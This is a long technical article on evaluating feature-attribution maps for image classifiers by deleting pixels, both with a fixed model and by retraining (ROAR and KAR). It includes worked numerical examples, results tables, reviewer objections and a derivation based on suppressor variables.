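# Removing pixels from training and test data to evaluate feature-attribution explanations

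## Testing an explanation by deleting pixels

A feature-attribution method scores the inputs of a neural network by how much they mattered to one of its predictions. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the scores form an attribution map with one number per pixel, usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Dozens of these methods exist, and they disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5. A common way to choose among the methods is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how much worse the classification becomes. Some researchers run this test on the original network. Others train a new network on images with the pixels already deleted, and a method that looks good on the original network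 can do no better than chance in this version of the test.

### Rankings without an answer key

An image classifier turns the colour values of an image into one score per class, usually scaled to add up to one like probabilities. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attribution map for the highest-scoring class holds 50,176 numbers, one per pixel. Sorting these numbers ranks the pixels. Cutting the ranking at some removal fraction, say the top 10%, gives a mask, which is the set of positions to delete from that image. The map is specific to one trained network, called the explained model, and another network with the same accuracy could have a quite different map.

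Researchers have no known correct ranking of pixels to check such a ranking against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if they knew what mattered to the model, they would not need to estimate it. Human annotations are not a reliable substitute, because a network may rely on things that people would not mark. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car by the road underneath. Comparing the explanation with a box drawn around the car would then penalise a correct explanation. The evidence can even lie in blank space. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) notes that a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly in the absence of strokes on the left, so a map that highlights the whole digit and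 nothing else explains little. Agreement with human annotations therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects what the model uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to produce correct explanations to compare against by generating images from known rules. This worked only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

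### The methods that the experiments compare

The simplest map is the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers. Each pixel's score is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, or how fast the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass that computes the gradient by also setting negative gradients to zero at every rectified linear unit (a unit that outputs zero for negative input).

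A gradient can understate the importance of a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034 even though moving x back to 0 lowers the output by 0.993. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, often a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. In the example, with 0 as the reference, this gives the full 0.993.

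Three further methods start from noisy copies of the image, 15 of them in the experiments of Hooker and colleagues, and compute a map for each copy. SmoothGrad averages the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares every score before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores in place of their mean. The choice matters more than it may seem. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in one copy and −2 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the other two methods give it 4. If the gradient is +2 both times, the results are 2 for SmoothGrad, 4 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 0 for VarGrad. (Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values, which would prevent the cancellation; Hooker and colleagues average the signed scores.)

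Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive part. It then stretches the result to the size of the image, which gives a smooth blob rather than the fine speckle the other methods produce.

### Held-out accuracy and distribution shift

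Developers split a labelled collection of images into three parts. The training images determine the network's weights, and the validation images guide choices such as when to stop training. The test images are set aside until the end, and the network's held-out accuracy is the share of them it labels correctly. Tomsett and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, into 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Their network's held-out accuracy was 86%.

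That 86% estimates how well the network would do on new pictures, but only on pictures of the same kind. The estimate no longer holds under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Training on clean photographs does not determine what a network should output for a photograph in which nine out of ten pixels are flat grey.

### Deletion with the model held fixed

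Fixed-model evaluation deletes pixels from test images only and leaves the weights of the explained model as they are. Samek and colleagues set out the procedure in roughly this form:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image and sort the positions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the first position on the list with a replacement value.
3. Run the explained model on the altered image and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
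4. Go on to the next position, leave the earlier deletions in place, and repeat for L steps.
5. Average the recorded scores over many images, draw them as a curve against the number of deletions, and take the area.

Their measure is the area over the curve, or AOPC. Write f(x₀) for the class score of the intact image and f(xₖ) for the score after k deletions:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, from k = 0 to L, of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], averaged over all images.

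The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the mean drop in the classifier's score as regions are deleted in the order the map ranks them. A good map ranks the important regions first, so it has a large AOPC. Samek and colleagues deleted blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and filled them with random values. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, and used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. As a baseline, they also deleted the same number of blocks in random order. A map that does no better than this random baseline is not useful for choosing which features to delete.

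Deletion can start from either end of the relevance ranking. With a good map, deleting the most relevant pixels first makes the score collapse early, while deleting the least relevant first keeps it high for as long as possible.

A four-pixel example illustrates both orders. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.90 with all pixels present, and deleting A lowers it by 0.50, B by 0.25, C by 0.10 and D not at all, regardless of which other pixels are missing. Map P ranks the pixels correctly as A, B, C, D, while map Q ranks them C, A, D, B.

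| Order of deletion | Intact | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map P, most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Map Q, most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Map P, least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Map Q, least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
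| Average over all random orders | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.425 |

Map P clearly beats the random baseline in both deletion orders, with a larger drop than the baseline when its top-ranked pixels are deleted first and a smaller one when they are deleted last. Map Q barely differs from the baseline. For each map, the two mean drops add up to 0.85, the four pixels' total contribution. The two drops add up to the total contribution in any model where pixels contribute independently and deletion runs to the end, so in such a model both orders always rank two maps the same way.

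In real networks, which combine pixels, the two deletion orders do give different rankings of attribution methods. Tomsett and colleagues tested four methods on their CIFAR-10 network, plus an edge detector, which finds outlines in the picture without using the network. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first and filled the gaps with the mean colour, the best method was gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, gradient × input came last and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector did well partly because it gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and filling those with the mean colour removes little that identifies the object.

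The replacement value also affects the ranking of methods. When Tomsett and colleagues switched from the mean colour to random colours, the top method under most relevant first changed from gradient × input to SHAP, which uses a game-theoretic rule for sharing credit. They observe that setting every pixel along an edge to the mean changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for their insertion test, which starts from an empty picture and adds the top-ranked pixels back. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. *FRInGe* (2026) uses blur in both directions. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) had to rule out what seems the cleanest solution,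 filling the hole with realistic content from an image generator. Its classifier detects AI-generated images, so the filling would have introduced the same evidence that the classifier uses.

### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Suppose the network's score for a class falls from 0.90 to 0.40 after some pixels are deleted. Those pixels may have carried the evidence for the class, or the altered image may be so unlike any training image that the network's output has little to do with what the pixels showed. The curve looks the same in both cases. This objection led Hooker and colleagues to propose retraining.

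Their evidence comes from ranking pixels at random, which uses no knowledge of the model. They tested ResNet-50, a standard image network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). When they deleted a random 90% of the pixels from the test images, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most pictures, so lost information cannot explain a fall to 0.5%.

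A shift already present before any pixels are deleted can distort the comparison of maps. Samek and colleagues trained a scene classifier on MIT Places and used it on test images from both MIT Places and SUN397. On MIT Places, the gradient maps at first did clearly better than random order, but on SUN397 they did worse. Samek and colleagues attributed the SUN397 result to images outside the range of the training data.

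Comparing every curve with the random baseline only partly helps. Random deletion scatters small holes across the image, while deletion guided by a Grad-CAM map removes one compact patch, and one kind of damage may affect a network much more than the other. The difference between the two curves then depends on both the quality of the ranking and the shape of the holes.

Fixed-model evaluation is still used because it needs no training and gives a result for each image. *Learn to Rank* (2026) even trains its explanation method to do well on deletion and insertion curves. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) used the curves to compare its learned masks with occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records the drop in score. The test used 500 ImageNet images and replaced pixels with noise matched to each image's mean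 and spread. The learned masks had an area under the deletion curve of 16.01%, against 18.66% for occlusion (lower is better). Their area under the insertion curve was 57.46%, against 57.20% (higher is better), a difference too small to mean much on 500 images. The objection to fixed-model evaluation is weaker here because the classifier had already been trained on noise-masked images, which is one way to prepare a model for deletion.

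### Measuring the information that is left

"Lost information" has an exact meaning, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, build their analysis of deletion tests on it. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, which is minus the sum of p × log₂ p over its possible values. The mutual information between an image x and its class C is the amount by which knowing the image reduces the uncertainty about the class:

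I(x; C) = H(C) − H(C|x),

where H(C) is the entropy of the class and H(C|x) the entropy that remains, on average, once the image is known.

If a collection of pictures is half cats and half dogs, the uncertainty about a picture's class, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. Suppose one pixel is dark in 75% of the cat pictures and 25% of the dog pictures. When the pixel is dark, the picture shows a cat with probability 0.75, and when it is light, the picture shows a dog with the same probability. Either way, the remaining entropy is −0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits, so the pixel carries 0.189 bits about the class. A second pixel that always has the same brightness as the first would add no information, and deleting only one of the two would lose none.

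Mutual information limits a classifier's best possible accuracy but doesn't determine it exactly. The pixel above carries 0.189 bits, and the best guess from it is right 75% of the time. A different pixel might reveal the class with certainty in 18.9% of the pictures and give no information about it in the rest. That pixel also carries 0.189 bits, but the best guess from it is right only about 59% of the time. These are the extremes for two equally common classes, so with 0.189 bits the best possible accuracy is between about 59% and 75%. These limits depend only on the altered images and their labels, and a network trained before the deletion can fall far below them.

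## Masking both training and test images: the ROAR experiments

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the pixels an attribution method ranks highest from both training and test images, then retrains the network from scratch. They measure held-out accuracy on the retrained network instead of the original because the retrained one has seen deleted pixels throughout its training. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method is rated.

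Retraining on fewer features is an older idea than ROAR. In recursive feature elimination, a researcher repeatedly retrains a model on a shrinking set of features to find the important ones. ROAR instead tests a ranking that came from elsewhere. On images, recursive feature elimination would also take one training run for every pixel dropped, while ROAR deletes thousands of pixels at once, and a different set from each image.

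### The procedure

1. Train a network on the intact training images. This is the explained model.
2. With the attribution method under test, compute a map for every training image and every test image.
3. Sort the pixels of each image by score and overwrite the top fraction with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value. Removal fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% give five altered versions of the whole dataset.
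4. On each altered training set, train a new network of the same architecture from random initial weights. Repeat this five times, because two runs on the same images can end in slightly different networks.
5. Measure the accuracy of each new network on the test images of the same altered version, and average the five results.
6. Do all of this again with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the explained model.

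A(g, t) is the average accuracy after deleting the fraction t of pixels chosen by method g. ROAR ranks method g above method h at that fraction if A(g, t) < A(h, t), and g does better than chance if A(g, t) < A(random, t). These accuracies can only be used to compare methods, because nobody knows how far accuracy would fall under a perfect ranking. An accuracy of 60% doesn't by itself show whether a method is good.

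### Why the training images change too

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, the workshop paper that preceded the published one, state their reason as a condition on the replacement value. A grey pixel is not neutral to a network that learned from photographs. In its training images, grey pixels belonged to roads, elephants and overcast skies, and the network may have learned to use them as evidence. For grey to carry no information, it has to occur in the data the network learned from, and it has to be unrelated to the class there. Step 3 puts the same grey into training images of every class, so a network that starts from random weights can learn to ignore it. The explained model never had that opportunity. (The argument covers the colour of the holes. Their positions may still differ from class to class.)

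A researcher can remove pixels from the training images, the test images, both, or neither. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in each case, where altered images are missing a random 90% of their pixels.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | What a change in accuracy can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 76.68% | Variation between training runs |
| Intact | Altered | 0.5% | Lost information, unfamiliar input, or both |
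| Altered | Intact | Not reported | Poorer training material, unfamiliar input, or both |
| Altered | Altered | 63.53% | Mainly lost information |

Altering only the training images also creates a distribution shift, because the network is then tested on intact images. Suppose an attribution map highlights the bird in every photograph of a bird, so that masking removes it. A network trained on the masked images has to recognise the species from branches and sky, but the test images also contain birds, which were missing from its training data. It might do well because the background cues still work, or badly because the unfamiliar birds disrupt its predictions. A researcher could not infer from either result whether the map had found the pixels that the explained model uses.

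Masking both the training and test images gives them the same kind of damage. The 13-point loss of accuracy that remains after retraining therefore comes mainly from lost information, though some of it may come from the new network's failure to learn from the remaining pixels.

### How the training and test sets differ

For ImageNet, the 50,000 validation images serve as the test set. The experiments also use Birdsnap, which has 47,386 training and 2,443 test photographs of birds, and Food 101, which has 75,750 training and 25,250 test photographs of food. Hooker and colleagues list no third set for any of the three datasets. They tuned the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) once for each dataset and used them for every variant. The ImageNet networks trained for 32,000 steps and the others for 20,000.

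Fixed training settings keep the comparison fair in one respect, since nobody could tune them to favour one attribution method. But settings that work well for intact images may work less well for heavily masked ones. Part of an accuracy drop could then come from poor training, and that part may differ between two methods whose masked images look very different.

Another asymmetry is that the explained model has seen the training images and their labels many times before it produces maps for them, but has never seen the test images. If a network's maps look different on images it has fitted closely, the retrained network learns from one kind of mask and is tested on another, so some distribution shift would remain after retraining. Hooker and colleagues do not measure this difference. One could measure it by splitting the training images into ten parts, training ten networks that each leave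 out one part, and computing each image's map with the network that had not seen it. Ten extra runs per dataset would add little to an experiment of this size, although the maps would then describe ten slightly different networks.

### Maps for the predicted class

Most attribution methods need a class as well as an image, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" can differ on the same picture. Hooker and colleagues compute every map for the class that the explained model predicts, rather than for the correct label. This matters because a mask that depends on the correct label can add information about that label to the test image.

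Suppose every picture in a collection contains the same two bright pixels, A and B, and nothing else. Pixel A raises the explained model's score for "cat", and B raises its score for "dog". Half of the pictures are labelled "cat" and half "dog", at random, so no network can exceed 50% accuracy. Maps computed for the true label rank A first in pictures labelled "cat" and B first in those labelled "dog". Once the top-ranked pixel is removed, a new network can classify every picture correctly by checking which pixel is left. With maps for the predicted class, identical pictures get identical masks, and accuracy stays at 50%.

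Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove a general version. Let F(y | x) be the probability of the label y given all the features x. They show that for some class-dependent methods and some data, the features that a map for the true label ranks highest predict the label better than the complete input does:

average of log F(y | top-ranked features) > average of log F(y | all features).

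Such a map gives low scores to features that count against the true label, so those features are removed when only the top-ranked ones are kept. In their example, a patient's chance of returning to hospital is 55% based on the full discharge summary, but might be 80% if the word "denies" were removed from "denies chest pain".

The inequality cannot hold for maps of the predicted class, because the prediction is computed from the image and a mask based on it adds no information beyond what the image contains. Jethani and colleagues prove that such maps do not leak the label on average, although for a single input they can make the predicted class look more probable than it is. The protection is probably weaker for the training images in ROAR, because the explained model has learned from their labels and usually predicts them more accurately than the labels of new images.

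If the mask itself reveals the label, the retrained network's accuracy rises. This makes an attribution map look worse in ROAR, which deletes the top-ranked pixels, and better in a test that keeps them.

### Results on three datasets

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 to produce the maps and trained the same architecture on the altered images. They report 18 estimators of pixel importance, although the methods they describe come to 15, or 17 with the random ranking and the edge detector. The methods include gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. They also applied SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to each of these three, and tried squaring the scores of each. With 18 estimators, five fractions of pixels, two versions (top-ranked pixels deleted or kept) and three datasets, there are 540 altered datasets.

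These are the ImageNet accuracies after retraining, and a lower accuracy means a better rating. For the three methods that use noisy copies, the accuracies are for the versions built on plain gradients.

| Ranking | 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.94 | 71.61 | 70.56 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
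| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.72 | 72.03 | 71.68 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 72.08 | 71.94 | 71.77 | 71.51 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 60.28 | 41.55 | 29.45 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |

At 90% deletion, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation leave the new network more accurate than random deletion does, by 3.2, 4.7 and 6.9 points respectively. The five runs with random deletion varied by only about 0.13 points, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain these gaps. Even deleting the pixels chosen by the edge detector lowers accuracy more than using any of the three methods at this fraction.

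The same thing happens, more strongly, on the other two datasets. On Food 101, deleting 90% of the pixels at random leaves an accuracy of 68.37%, while deleting those ranked highest by the three methods leaves between 75.69% and 80.87%. On Birdsnap, random deletion leaves 38.12%, and the three methods leave between 56.08% and 60.30%. In the most extreme case, a network trained on Birdsnap without the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad over integrated gradients ranked highest reached 66.65%, the same accuracy as on intact images.

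Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods do worse than random deletion at every fraction of pixels removed, but their results contain an exception. When 10% of the pixels are removed, guided backpropagation lowers accuracy slightly more than random deletion on all three datasets, by 0.4 points on ImageNet, 0.6 on Food 101 and 1.6 on Birdsnap. This advantage is gone on ImageNet and Birdsnap when 30% are removed. The result at 10% suggests that the very top of a ranking can be informative even when the rest is not, which a single comparison at 90% would not show.

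SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad perform far better than the other methods. Deleting the 30% of pixels that VarGrad ranks highest lowers the retrained ImageNet network's accuracy more than deleting 90% at random. Squaring the basic methods' scores without averaging over noisy copies makes them only slightly better than random, so squaring alone cannot account for most of the gain. Another possible cause is that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce compact masks.

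The two methods also give almost the same results as each other. For a pixel with gradients g₁ to g₁₅ in the 15 noisy copies, the variance is

mean of g² − (mean of g)².

The term on the left is the SmoothGrad-Squared score. If positive and negative gradients mostly cancel, the mean of g is close to zero, and VarGrad ranks the pixels almost as SmoothGrad-Squared does. Hooker and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the similarity. It would also be consistent with the poor performance of plain SmoothGrad, which ranks pixels by that near-zero mean.

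No method is best on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad applied to plain gradients gives the best pixel rankings on ImageNet and Food 101. On Birdsnap, the same two methods do best when applied to guided backpropagation, lowering accuracy to about 5.2% with 90% of pixels removed.

Some of the results are hard to explain by lost information alone. With guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, accuracy after retraining rises from 55.47% at 50% deletion to 59.76% at 90%, even though greying out more pixels adds no colour information. Either the networks trained less well on the half-deleted images, or the positions of the greyed-out pixels were themselves informative.

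On ImageNet, no reported accuracy exceeds 73.96%, whether pixels are deleted or kept, even when only the lowest-ranked tenth of the image is missing. The accuracy on clean images is 76.68%. Hooker and colleagues prepared the training images as test images are normally prepared, without the random crops that usually improve training, and this may have lowered accuracy somewhat even without pixel removal. The comparison between methods remains fair, but at small removal fractions the gap from 76.68% may overstate the effect of deletion.

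The five runs per dataset capture only part of the uncertainty, because they vary the retrained network but use maps from a single stored copy of the explained model. Another copy, trained from a different random start, could produce different maps and so a different result. This would be unlikely to eliminate the large gap between VarGrad and random deletion, but differences of one or two points between methods are less certain.

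### Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead

In KAR (Keep And Retrain), the researcher keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, replaces all others with the mean colour and retrains as before. A better map should now give higher accuracy, because the pixels it ranks highest should be enough to recognise the class.

KAR separates the methods much less than ROAR does. When half of the ImageNet pixels remain, the accuracies for all 12 attribution methods in the results table lie between 71.09% and 72.66%, a range of less than two points, compared with 33 points in ROAR at the same fraction. Hooker and colleagues conclude that KAR is a poor way to tell methods apart and that finding pixels worth keeping is the easier task.

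Redundancy would make KAR easier to pass than ROAR. If the same clue to the class appears in ten places, a map passes KAR by ranking any one of them near the top, but it has to rank all ten highly to do well in ROAR.

The results look stranger when only a tenth of each image is left. KAR keeps the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels, while ROAR removes the highest-ranked 90% and leaves the lowest-ranked tenth. The table compares the ImageNet accuracies.

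| Ranking | Highest-ranked tenth left (KAR) | Lowest-ranked tenth left (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.47 | 70.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Edge detector | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

The table is ordered from the best KAR result to the worst, which is exactly the reverse of the ranking by ROAR. The two tests can disagree at a single fraction even if pixels contribute independently, because strong pixels may fall in both the highest and the lowest tenth of a map.

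For guided backpropagation, the two columns are almost equal. A network learned about as much from the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels as from the highest-ranked tenth. Both tenths probably preserve a rough sketch of the whole picture, which would help a network in either test. With SmoothGrad-Squared, by contrast, removing the top-ranked pixels leaves very little usable information, yet those pixels alone are no better than a random tenth. This could happen if most of the evidence lies in a compact region, since the top tenth would then show only a fragment of the object.

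The 53.38% for VarGrad may come from a misprint or a failed run, because it differs from SmoothGrad-Squared's result by ten points, while the two are within a tenth of a point at every other KAR fraction on ImageNet. If the correct figure were 63.38%, for example, VarGrad would change places with SmoothGrad-Squared and the rest of the ranking would stay the same.

### What a drop in accuracy implies

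Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the maps describe the original model, not the retrained one, although both have the same architecture. They defend the procedure by considering what can happen to the accuracy.

If the retrained model's accuracy drops, Hooker and colleagues think it very likely that the deleted pixels were informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless to the model, either because they were unrelated to the class or because the model could not use the relationship (a linear model, for instance, may miss a non-linear one). Or other pixels may have held the same information. Hooker and colleagues propose to detect such redundancy by measuring accuracy after removing different fractions of the pixels. Accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone, as it does in their test on artificial data.

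The case for reading a drop in this way is fairly good. Without VarGrad's top 30% of pixels, the new ImageNet network reached 57.48% accuracy, while the explained model reaches 76.68% on the intact images. If the new network used the remaining pixels about as well as any network of its kind could, a good part of the explained model's extra accuracy must come from something in the deleted 30%. But that is about 15,000 pixels in each image, and the drop does not show which of them the explained model used or whether VarGrad ranked them correctly.

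An accuracy that stays high is much harder to interpret. The explained model may have relied heavily on the deleted pixels, while the new network may have found similar information in other pixels. Hooker and colleagues discuss this problem for algorithms that select features explicitly, such as linear models with L1 regularization, a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose two inputs are duplicates and such a model uses only one. A correct map ranks that input first, ROAR deletes it, and the new model uses the duplicate instead, with no loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting all inputs that the original model is known not to use before retraining, so that the new model cannot use them either.

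They think deep networks avoid this limitation because such networks do not explicitly select inputs. That seems too generous, since a deep network can also come to depend on one of several equivalent clues. Its weights do not show which inputs it ignores, so nobody would know what to delete beforehand.

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper made the same point with a different example. Some images of handwritten digits contain a decoy in the corner that reveals the correct label. If a network uses only the corner, a map that highlights only the corner explains it accurately. But when ROAR deletes the corner and trains a new network, that network uses the digit instead, so the accurate map scores poorly. A map that also highlighted the digit would score better, even though the original network does not use the digit. The reviewer called the idea "simple, original,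 and clever", but asked for a clearer statement of what ROAR measures, since it does not test whether a map is faithful to the original network.

The other two reviewers were more concerned with the results. One thought it a serious weakness that ROAR could hardly distinguish most of the methods, except SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and raised the rating only after discussion. This reviewer suspected that ROAR might favour coarse or fine maps regardless of how well they describe the model. Both reviewers asked for a test with a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. The published paper does not include one and gives the scale of the experiments as the reason for not adding more methods.

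The same reviewer also suggested a less demanding experiment, which was to train two copies of the network from different random starts and compare their maps, including the final 10% of pixels that ROAR identifies as important. Large differences might help explain why the basic methods did so badly. The reviewer noted that the paper uses ROAR to evaluate attribution methods but does not really evaluate ROAR itself, but thought this acceptable because researchers had no agreed standard for such a test.

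### The cost of retraining

The experiment required 2,700 training runs, five for each of the 540 altered datasets. The 900 runs on ImageNet alone add up to 28.8 million training steps. Producing the maps also takes a lot of computation. SmoothGrad over integrated gradients computes 25 gradients for each of 15 noisy copies, or 375 gradients per image and about 500 million for the training and test images of ImageNet. A researcher can reuse a map at every removal fraction, but must retrain the networks for each method and fraction. Adding a new method to the ROAR comparison therefore takes another 25 runs per dataset.

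Jethani and colleagues object to the amount of computation that retraining requires and to the fact that a retrained network can adapt to the masks. Sarpong and Commey, in their 2026 survey, are more favourable. They say that researchers have applied retraining at small scale because it requires so much computation, although the original ImageNet experiments were large. They rate ROAR and KAR together as "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because both control for distribution shift. They also call KAR the dual of ROAR, which suggests that the two agree more than the ImageNet accuracies show. In their table of evaluation metrics, the only limitation they list for the pair is the computation required. The reviewers' objection that ROAR does not test the original model also belongs there, since more computation would not resolve it.

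## A sixteen-feature example: what fixed and retrained models measure

The reviewer's objection that ROAR does not test the original network is hard to settle using ImageNet, but easier using artificial data that can be solved by hand. Hooker and colleagues built such a dataset to show why retraining is necessary, but solving it shows that the original model depends on features that retraining makes look irrelevant.

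### The data and the published result

Each example has 16 features, x, and a label, y:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise.

Each example has its own random numbers z and η and a list ε of 16 more, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors a and d are the same for every example. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only the first four features contain z, which determines the label. All the features share the noise η, in proportions set by d, and this noise is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. The last term adds a little separate noise to each feature.

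Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by minimising the squared error. They then deleted features in the correct order of importance, in reverse order, and in random order. The reversed ranking deletes the 12 features without z first, so they treat it as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy under this ranking fell quickly when the model was held fixed. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the four containing z remained.

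They conclude that the fixed model makes a completely wrong ranking look informative, while ROAR shows that it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues later reused the same data to test a recursive variant of ROAR.

### Why features without the signal get weight

Removing features that are unrelated to the label can lower a model's accuracy. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the ROAR paper, had already explained how this happens. Suppose one feature is the label plus some noise, and a second feature is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the label exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second feature's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second feature contains no information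 about the label.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model then needs the patient's age to judge whether the blood pressure is high.

The 12 features without z have the same role in the artificial data. The derivation below is original to this reference. It assumes unlimited training data and replaces deleted features with their mean, zero.

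Least-squares weights are proportional to the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, multiplied by the covariance of each feature with the label. That second part is a multiple of a, because z reaches the features only through a. The noise has covariance ddᵀ + 0.01 I, where I is the identity matrix. The signal adds 0.01 aaᵀ, which changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. Inverting the noise covariance gives

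w ∝ a − d (d·a) / (0.01 + |d|²),

where d·a is the sum of the products of matching entries and |d|² is the sum of the squares of d. For a feature without z, the entry of a is zero, but the second term remains. It vanishes only if the feature contains no shared noise or if d·a happens to be zero.

Let a = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) and d = (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, …, 1). Then d·a = 2 and |d|² = 16, so the model subtracts about 0.125 times d from a. The weights are 0.875 for features 1 to 3, 1.125 for feature 4 and −0.125 for each of the other 12. The shared noise enters the model's score with a factor of 3 × 0.875 − 1.125 = 1.5 through the first four features and 12 × (−0.125) = −1.5 through the other 12, so it cancels almost completely. Without those 12 features, the score is 0.375 z + 1.5 η plus a little separate noise, so the shared noise is four times as strong as the signal.

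A new model trained on the first four features alone has |d|² = 4, and the same formula gives weights of about 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The shared noise cancels again, since 3 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Feature 4 now cancels the noise in place of the missing 12 features, because the noise enters it with the opposite sign from the other three.

If s is the factor on z in the score and n is the standard deviation of all the noise in it, the accuracy is

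1/2 + (1/π) arctan(s/n).

| Case | Factor on z | Factor on η | Separate noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 features | 0.375 | 0.001 | 0.194 | 84.8% |
| 12 deleted, model fixed | 0.375 | 1.500 | 0.189 | 57.7% |
| 12 deleted, model retrained | 0.300 | 0.005 | 0.173 | 83.3% |

The next table shows the accuracy as features are deleted. The "worst ranking" deletes the features without z first, and the random column averages over all possible sets of deleted features.

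| Features deleted | Fixed model, worst ranking | Fixed model, random | Retrained model, worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 63.4% | 84.7% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 63.8% | 84.4% |
| 12 | 57.7% | 54.3% | 83.3% |

This agrees with the published result, including the nearly flat curve after retraining. The next result depends on which of the four remaining features is deleted first. Deleting feature 1 leaves a retrained model at 82.5%, but deleting feature 4 leaves it at 53.2%, because the other three contain signal and shared noise in the same proportion, so no weighting can separate them. Madsen and colleagues call the four features mutually redundant, but they aren't in this version of the data.

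### Is the fixed model's loss an artefact?

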